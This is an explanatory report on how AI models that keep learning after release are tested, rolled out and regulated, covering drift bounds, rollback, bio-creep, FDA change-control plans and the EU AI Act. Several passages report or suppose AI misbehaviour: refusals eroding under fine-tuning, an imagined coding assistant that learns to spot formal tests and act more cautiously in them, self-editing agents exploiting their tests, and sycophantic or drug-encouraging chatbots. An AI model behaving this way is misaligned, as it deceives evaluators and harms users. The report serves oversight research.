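Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, repeated training can turn a small effect into a large one. Suppose careful fine-tuning has produced a model that agrees with a false belief only 1% of the time. With the same reward gap and training strength as before, one round of training raises this to 2.7%, an increase a test could easily miss. But if each round starts from the previous version and the gap stays the same, the odds of agreement multiply by 2.72 each time, so after five rounds the model agrees 60% of the time.

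## Which automatic checks stand in for a person's approval, and what do they miss?

If one round of training raises agreement with false beliefs from 1% to 2.7%, as in the last example, the company has to notice before the next round builds on it. A company that releases several versions a day usually relies on software to catch such changes.

The most common check is a regression test before release. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* documents a Google tool that runs one. In its example, a new model's accuracy must be at least 50% and no lower than the last passing version's. The tool marks a model that meets both conditions as "blessed", and another program then deploys it. A developer can also require the model to pass on separate slices of the data, such as taxi trips that start at different hours. If the developer names no slices, the tool checks only the overall score.

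An overall score can rise while the system loses abilities. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that edit their own skills and keep any edit that improves the average test score. In the worst case, an agent accepted an edit that made it fail 45.6% of the test items it could solve before.

Their remedy compares the old and new versions item by item. Suppose an edit fixes five items and breaks three. The average goes up, but an edit with no real effect would do at least this well 36% of the time. Eight fixes and no breakages would happen by luck only 0.4% of the time, so the stricter rule accepts the second edit and rejects the first. Under this rule, breakages fell to zero on three of the five benchmarks, and the agents finished with higher scores on all of them. But the rule can reject small, real improvements. It also reuses the same test items for every edit, so it limits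 the risk of error in one comparison but not over a long series of edits.

### The comparison version

A test also needs a baseline, and the obvious choice is the version already in service. Suppose each new checkpoint can score up to 1% lower than the previous one, and one ships every five hours. These figures are hypothetical, because Cursor hasn't published its threshold for Composer. After 30 days and 144 releases, the test would allow a score as low as 0.99 to the power 144, or about 24% of the original.

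| Time since the first version | Releases | Lowest score allowed, compared with the previous version | Lowest score allowed, compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 14 days | 67 | 51% | 99% |
| 30 days | 144 | 24% | 99% |

All 144 releases pass. This is the worst case, in which each release lowers the score by the full amount allowed, and many updates would raise it instead. Comparing each release with a fixed version removes the problem with almost no extra work, because the company only has to keep one old checkpoint and its results.

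In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. The original model complied with 5.8% of harmful requests. This rose to 30.4% after the code training, stayed at 30.4% after the news summaries, and rose to 43.3% after the science questions. A comparison with the previous version would have found nothing wrong with the second update, although the model was by then complying with about five times as many harmful requests as the original.

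Statisticians who study medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep". In the simulations reported in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules with no limit on the overall error rate. Rules with such a limit controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

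Comparing a model only with its first version doesn't protect later gains. If the model's score rises from 80 to 90 and then drops back to 80, it still matches the first version. A company therefore needs to compare each update with both the first version and the latest one.

### How small a loss can a test detect?

A rule that allows a 1% loss works only if the test can measure a 1% loss. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared models with themselves, where any difference must be noise, and then calculated the smallest change that each test would detect 80% of the time. This was about 3 to 11 percentage points for tests with 180 questions (30 questions in six wordings each), and 11 to 23 points for a test with 35 harmful requests.

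Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. By that rule, detecting a one-point drop in refusals would take roughly 4,000 to 19,000 harmful requests. Even moving the same model to a different server changed one of Kaplan's readings by up to 3 points.

Test settings also affect what a check catches. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would turn down chances to gain resources or influence it didn't need. When the model reasoned before answering, it turned them down about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it turned them down 30 percentage points less often. A company that tests with reasoning on, then lets customers turn it off to save money, could miss nearly all of this change.

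The risk of error also adds up over many releases, as it does over many bandit experiments. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set one limit for the whole sequence and give each attempt a shrinking share of it:

error allowed at attempt k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

Here δ is the chance, over the entire sequence, of accepting at least one change that isn't an improvement. If δ is 5%, the first attempt may use 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and the 144th about 0.0002%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts follow.

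This check can require a lot of data, and later attempts require more. With one of their formulas, about 203,000 fresh examples are enough to give a one-point improvement an 80% chance of passing on the first attempt. On the 144th attempt, about 474,000 are enough for the same chance. Other tests may need fewer. The guarantee also holds only if the measure of success stays the same and the system can't alter the code that tests it. Wu and colleagues tried the method on a real image model, but made only two attempts, one of which passed.

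Agents that edit themselves make these conditions harder to meet. The agent may learn to exploit weaknesses in the test, and each accepted edit changes the situations the agent later faces. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a shared error budget to such edits but acknowledges that it doesn't prove the combination safe.

### A few users first, then rollback

Some failures appear only with real users, so many companies release a new version to a small group and watch what happens. GrowthBook, which sells software for this, describes a typical schedule in *How to test multiple prompts in production (without chaos)*. The new version goes to 10% of users, then 25%, 50%, 75% and finally everyone. With a four-day monitoring period, the new version reaches all users by the end of the first day, and monitoring continues for the other three.

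During this time the software tracks "guardrail" metrics, such as error rates, waiting times and thumbs-down ratings. If one of them gets worse by a statistically significant amount, however small, the software restores the old version. A newer page of GrowthBook's documentation adds a milder response. If certain other metrics drop, the software pauses the release until they recover.

This schedule is too long for Composer's five-hour cycle, because Cursor could release 19 more versions in four days. If Cursor shortened the schedule to five hours, each version would reach everyone after 75 minutes, before many programmers had finished the task they were using it for.

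GrowthBook advises customers to ship the new version if the results are still inconclusive when monitoring ends. That is reasonable for a change to a button's wording, but for an AI model it means that a version that causes harm too rarely to show up in the metrics ships to everyone by default. A harm that users enjoy won't trigger a rollback either, because vulnerable people who get the flattery they want don't press thumbs-down.

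False alarms limit how many metrics a company can track. Spotify calculates that ten metrics with a 5% false alarm rate each will produce about one false alarm every other release. At Composer's release pace, that would be more than two a day. Spotify recommends automatic rollback for metrics where "worse" has only one meaning, and human review for those that need interpretation, such as revenue. Crashes are suited to automatic rollback, but deciding whether an assistant has become too agreeable takes interpretation, so the problem at OpenAI in April 2025 was a poor candidate for an automatic rule.

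AWS, Amazon's cloud service, warns customers that its automatic rollback doesn't work unless they have set up alarms.

Even a successful rollback restores only the software. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that rollback covers only the effects it was designed to recover, and recommends separate authorisation and spending limits for consequential actions. If an agent has emailed a customer's records to the wrong company, restoring an older checkpoint won't retrieve them. The company also has to discard the training data that the bad version collected, or the next update may learn the same fault.

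### Evaluations that expire

Outside testers have a harder task than the company because they usually examine one version. A January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights from users' reactions for six months.

CodeBot's abilities may drift. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot may get better at exploiting such flaws as a result, which would make earlier tests of its hacking ability out of date. Its refusals may also weaken. Some users object to a refusal by explaining that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If training rewards whatever satisfies these users, CodeBot learns that it should usually comply when someone objects. It then helps people it would once have refused,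 even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise formal tests by their style and behave more cautiously in them than with ordinary users.

If a government institute tested CodeBot before release, its report would accurately describe a version that users no longer have. With a new release every five hours, a two-week evaluation would be 67 versions behind when it finished. If the institute tested continuously instead, the model could learn from the test questions and get better at passing without getting safer.

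The essay's scenarios are imagined, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results make the erosion of refusals more believable, because their models lost refusals without any users objecting. Averaged over all six orders of the three tasks, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. Scores on the three tasks didn't reflect this increase. These were small models from 2024 that learned from fixed sets of examples, so the figures don't show how fast a live product would change.

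The essay makes four proposals:

- drift bounds, which keep a model within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined and trigger a new evaluation if it goes further
- update logs, which record what the model learned after release
- compartmentalisation, which separates the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn
- continuous certification, in which regulators monitor the model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once

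"None of these are fully developed," it says, and at the end of 2026 they have reached quite different stages.

### Measuring the distance from a tested version

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes research software that enforces a drift bound. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on medicine, law and programming in turn. After each subject, the software gave the model 200 harmful requests and compared its refusal rate with the original model's. If the rate fell below 95% of the original, the software ran a short course of extra safety training and tested again. It also steered every update away from the weights that mattered most for safety.

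Ordinary training cut the model's safety score from 91.4 to 43.6. With SafeAnchor the score ended at 85.2, and the model did almost as well on the three subjects as it did with ordinary training. The steering probably accounts for most of the difference in safety, because the 95% limit triggered repairs after only three of 15 updates. The program also has no final stop, so it continues even if two rounds of repair fail.

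A more general approach is to measure how far all of a model's answers have moved. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, did this for three models of about a billion weights, small enough to learn from one person on a laptop. The models trained on central bank statements, then science questions, then arithmetic. After each stage, the researchers gave them a fixed set of prompts and compared their probabilities for the next token with those of the untrained version, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

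drift = Σ p_new × ln(p_new / p_original)

The sum covers every possible next token. Suppose the original model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "No" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. The drift is zero if those probabilities stay the same, 0.04 if the split moves to 80/20, and 0.51 if it moves to 50/50.

| Model | Drift after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Final average accuracy |
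|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.0 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 59% |

Gemma drifted furthest and ended with the lowest accuracy, which suggests that drift is related to accuracy. But Llama and Qwen drifted about equally far, and Llama got much worse at arithmetic while Qwen got slightly better. A drift limit of 3 would have stopped both. When Paula and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks, the link between drift and accuracy almost disappeared. They conclude that the measure needs more validation before anyone uses it to decide when to intervene.

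Keeping a model close to its tested version also preserves that version's faults. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado penalised changes to the model's output on 500 saved prompts. This kept Llama's compliance with harmful requests at 4.9%, but left Mistral 7B's at 46.7%, because the original Mistral had complied with 52.1%. Training Mistral on examples of good refusals cut its compliance to 1.0%, but also made it refuse 66.4% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, up from 13.0%.

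The Oxford essay expresses hope that developers will eventually monitor the mechanisms inside a model that produce refusals, which could be quicker than asking it thousands of questions. The early evidence is mixed. Kaplan's readings of Qwen's internal activity revealed the change that reasoning had hidden, but they also changed a lot after training on correct advice. In Mistral, the internal pattern linked to refusal barely changed in the version that complied with 46.7% of harmful requests, and changed much more in the version that complied with 1.0%. A limit on changes to that pattern would therefore have rejected the safer version.

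### Logs and separate parts

Update logs and compartmentalisation already work for systems that learn by writing text. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes an agent that writes new rules for itself in a separate store while its model stays fixed. Each rule is provisional until it passes a trial on past or new tasks, and a person can read or remove it later. Teams that keep an agent's instructions under version control have a similar setup.

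Changes to a model's weights are harder to check. A company could save every checkpoint and every batch of training data, and use this record to find when a fault first appeared. But the record wouldn't show what the model had learned from a given batch, because each update makes small changes to many weights.

LoRA stores everything new in separate, extra weights, which makes the learning easy to remove but doesn't protect the model's safety behaviour while those weights are in use. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used LoRA, as did Guo and colleagues, and in both cases the extra weights changed the model's answers even though the weights behind its refusals were still there.

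Continuous certification is the furthest from working in practice. Companies can monitor their own products with tools like GrowthBook's, but under the essay's proposal regulators would be able to monitor them too, which depends on legal powers as much as on software.

### A script or a reviewer?

One argument for letting software approve releases is that nobody can examine nearly five versions a day with the care that a chatbot release gets. A tired reviewer who approves everything only adds delay. Another is that small changes are easier to trace and undo. OpenAI's flattering update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. If the company had released them one at a time, it might have seen when the flattery appeared and removed only that change.

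Small changes are harder to detect. Suppose each release lowers the refusal rate by 0.3 points, and the test reliably detects only drops of 11 points. Comparing each release with the previous one will probably never reveal the loss, while comparing it with a fixed version will reveal it after about 37 releases, or nearly eight days. By then, undoing the damage means discarding a week of learning.

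Tests also cover only the failures that someone foresaw. OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about a model that had passed every test, none of which measured sycophancy. Monitoring can catch some unforeseen failures, as it did when Composer began asking needless questions, but only after they have affected users. That is tolerable when the harm is a few wasted minutes, but it is a poor way to discover that an assistant has started helping people write malware. The case for a person's approval is therefore strongest where a mistake can't be undone.

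A company could divide approval between software and people. Software would release small changes as long as the model stayed close to a fixed version. Once a week, reviewers would spend a day or two examining the current checkpoint, about one release in 34, and if they approved it, it would become the new fixed version. This catches slow changes that no test measures, provided the reviewers talk to the old version as well as the new one.

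Even with the weekly reset, however, small losses still compound, only more slowly. If the reviewers accept a 1% loss every week, the score can fall to 59% of its starting point in a year. To detect this decline, the company would also have to keep the first tested version and compare every candidate with it.

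## What does the law require of systems that keep learning after release?

The company in the last example could probably skip its weekly review, or throw away its first tested version, without breaking any law. A company that sells medical software in the United States has less freedom. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can let the software keep changing after release, but the company has to describe the changes in advance and commit to a way of testing them. The European Union has adopted similar rules for AI systems it considers high-risk, but they don't apply yet. Neither set of rules covers most coding assistants and chatbots.

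### Approving a plan

Normally, a maker that significantly changes a medical device has to apply to the FDA again before selling the new version. Software that retrained every month could need 12 applications a year. In December 2022, Congress wrote into law an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then release any change that follows the plan without applying again.

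The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The agency issued a new version in August 2025, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the same three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
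- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

The FDA recommends that the maker list a small number of specific changes that it can test. "Improve the model" would be too vague, but "retrain on new scans from the same type of machine to reduce false alarms" might be acceptable.

The maker has to keep its test data away from the people and software doing the retraining, and the data should generally come from different hospitals. The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the latest one to guard against bio-creep. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows the cause was unrelated to the plan.

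These recommendations are not binding, but a maker must follow an authorised plan. If it departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale.

### A scan reader with a floor

Suppose a company sells software that flags chest scans that may show lung cancer. The original version flags 92% of cancers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans.

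The company's plan allows it to retrain the software every three months. The company tests each new version on 1,000 scans with cancer and 10,000 without. It may release the version if the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity stays above 90% and the false alarm rate is no higher than 6%.

| Version | Cancers found | False alarms | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 925 | 480 | Releases it |
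| April | 915 | 450 | Records a failure and keeps the January version |
| July | 960 | 1,200 | Records a failure and keeps the January version |
| October | 930 | 490 | Releases it, but applies to the FDA before offering a new ability to detect collapsed lungs |

April's version fails even though it found 91.5% of the cancers, which is above the floor. The test included only 1,000 cancer scans, so the version's true sensitivity could plausibly be just under 90%.

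July's version found the most cancers, but it would send about 700 more healthy people in every 10,000 for follow-up than the original. A rule that set only a minimum sensitivity would have allowed it, along with software that flagged every scan.

The FDA approved the floor, the false alarm limit and the retraining method before any of these versions existed, and its staff didn't have to see January's version. Of the four decisions in the first section, the company and the FDA jointly set the success criterion and the limits. The test result then determined whether a version was released.

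The patients' safety therefore depends on how good the rule is. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test cancers are in people under 40. The original version found 45 of these and 875 of the other 950, while January's version finds 35 and 890. The total has risen from 920 to 925, so the new version passes, although it misses three times as many cancers in people under 40. The FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they will test separately, but a group that nobody thought to list gets no separate test.

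### When the maker has to apply again

October's version had learned something useful that the plan didn't cover. In a similar example from the FDA, a maker retrains a patient monitor to detect dangerous changes in condition more reliably, and the new model can also predict those changes before they begin. The maker's plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission before it can advertise that ability.

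A planned change can also require a new submission if the maker doesn't follow the protocol. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it promised to use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) confirms that the August 2025 version of the guidance still explains when a change needs a new submission.

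The law also limits how losses in performance can pass from one product to the next. US makers can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the older one as it was before those changes. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

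### Can the update be automatic?

The FDA says each plan for changing a product after release should specify whether people or software will put the changes into effect, and how often. The agency says it "will consider" plans with automatic changes, but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers limit what the software may change and discuss the plan with the agency before submitting an application.

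A plan should also specify whether every customer gets the same update. If 200 hospitals each had a copy that retrained monthly on local patients' data, there would be 2,400 new versions a year. Before investigating a missed cancer, the maker would have to find out which version had processed the patient's scan.

Someone at the company may have to review an update even when the FDA doesn't. US quality rules have long required device makers to review and approve design changes, and the FDA expects makers to follow those rules when they use a plan.

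Fibresolve, an authorised device with a plan, analyses CT scans of the lungs to help doctors diagnose a form of scarring. According to its public FDA summary, quoted by the consultancy Innolitics, the maker evaluates changes with statistical tests it chose in advance, to ensure "at minimum, non-inferior absolute performance". Non-inferior means no worse than the comparison version by more than a set margin. This standard determines which changes qualify, but it would suit both planned and automatic releases, so it isn't evidence that Fibresolve updates itself.

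The eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, now defines one type of device as software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical scans and has planned changes in its specifications. The FDA (2026) published an order classifying this type of device in June.

### The European version

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also lets companies plan changes in advance. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which qualify either because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of their use, such as ranking job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

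The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

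Suppose a hiring tool retrains every week on recruiters' decisions, and its provider has documented the retraining and limits on the tool's error rates. Updates within those limits need no new assessment. If the provider starts selling the tool to help companies choose whom to dismiss, the tool needs a new assessment because its purpose has changed. If retraining makes the tool much less accurate for older applicants, it probably needs one too, even though no engineer intended the change. The definition depends on how the system changed, regardless of whether a person or a training program caused it.

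In the US, the FDA reviews the plan for a medical device, but for hiring tools and most other uses on the EU's high-risk list, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The same company can therefore write the plan, approve it and decide whether an update fell within it. An authority can check this later, but nobody outside the company has to approve the plan first.

### Biased loops and monitoring

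Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also take measures against any loops that remain.

A hiring tool could easily create a feedback loop. Suppose 100 equally good applicants come from each of two universities, and the tool ranks those from the first university higher. Recruiters interview 40 people from the first and 10 from the second, then hire half of each group. If the tool learns from the number of hires, the 20 hires from the first university and five from the second lead it to rank the first university's applicants even higher next time.

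The provider could instead train the tool on the share of interviews that lead to a hire, which is 50% for both groups. It could also ask recruiters to interview a few applicants at random, as MSN's software did when it showed some articles at random. Article 15(4) doesn't prescribe either remedy or set an acceptable level of bias. It covers only bias that feeds back into the system, so a feedback loop that gradually made the tool overconfident might not break this rule. It could still break the Act's requirements on accuracy.

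Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lives by collecting and analysing performance data and checking whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. For a system that learns, this monitoring is the main chance to notice that a planned series of updates has changed the system in ways the provider didn't anticipate.

### When the European rules start

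Companies don't have to follow these high-risk rules yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. These are the dates now in force:

| Rules for | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses on the EU's list, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
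| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. If it publishes them on that date, providers of hiring tools would have three months to use the template before the rules apply.

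Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

This exemption is hard to apply to a system that never stops changing. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as much the same as a substantial modification, and whether a modification is substantial depends on what the provider planned in the first conformity assessment. A hiring tool released in 2026 may never have had that assessment, in which case there is no list of planned changes to compare its updates with. A regulator could argue that any retraining that affects compliance brings the tool under the rules. The provider could reply that only the weights have changed, not the design. If the provider is right, the tool could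 keep learning for years without having to follow the rules on feedback loops.

### What applies to a coding assistant or chatbot?

Writing code and answering general questions aren't on the EU's high-risk list. If Cursor's customers used Composer to build a hiring tool, the hiring tool would be high-risk, but Composer generally wouldn't be. Cursor therefore doesn't need a change plan for Composer under Article 43(4), and the duty to limit biased feedback loops doesn't apply. These requirements generally don't apply to ChatGPT either, even if a new version flatters its users.

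The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind these products. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation up to date, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Documentation that describes a live training process could stay accurate through hundreds of releases, because the process stays the same even as the model's behaviour changes.

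Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the EU considers a possible source of "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties continue after release, so a provider can't rely on its first tests indefinitely. But the article doesn't specify how much a model may change before it needs new tests, and the provider doesn't need anyone's approval for a rule about updates.

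The Commission recommends a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply, but only official standards give companies a legal presumption that they have met their duties. The Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

Two of the Act's other rules apply to chatbots more widely. Companies must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, but they don't have to disclose that its weights have changed. The Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban could apply to a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to encourage vulnerable users to take drugs, but a regulator would have to decide whether a technique that no developer intended was used "purposefully".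 Everyday flattery would rarely cause enough harm to fall under the ban.

The 2026 amendments gave the EU stronger means of investigating these products. When the same company develops both the model and the product built on it, the Commission's AI Office now usually supervises the product. The office can demand access to the system, inspect the company's premises and order it to keep relevant data and documents. Such an order could stop a company from deleting old checkpoints or training records during an investigation. These powers help enforce existing duties but don't create a duty to get updates approved.

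In the United States, the FDA's rules apply to software intended for medical purposes such as diagnosis, so they don't cover a coding assistant or a chatbot sold for general use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. An update that takes five hours might never count as a substantial modification on its own, even if a month of such updates changed the model a lot.

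A coding assistant that retrains on data from its users can therefore change several times a day without a regulator having approved the changes or the rule for releasing them. It would be difficult to extend the medical approach to such a system. An AI that reads scans for cancer has one task, and doctors can establish whether a patient had the disease. Composer may write anything from a game to a payment system, and a security flaw in its code may stay hidden for months. A regulator could still set minimum scores for the things that tests can measure, such as how often the model refuses to write malware or avoids known types of security flaw. Cursor would then need permission to lower those minimums, but not to release each version that met them.
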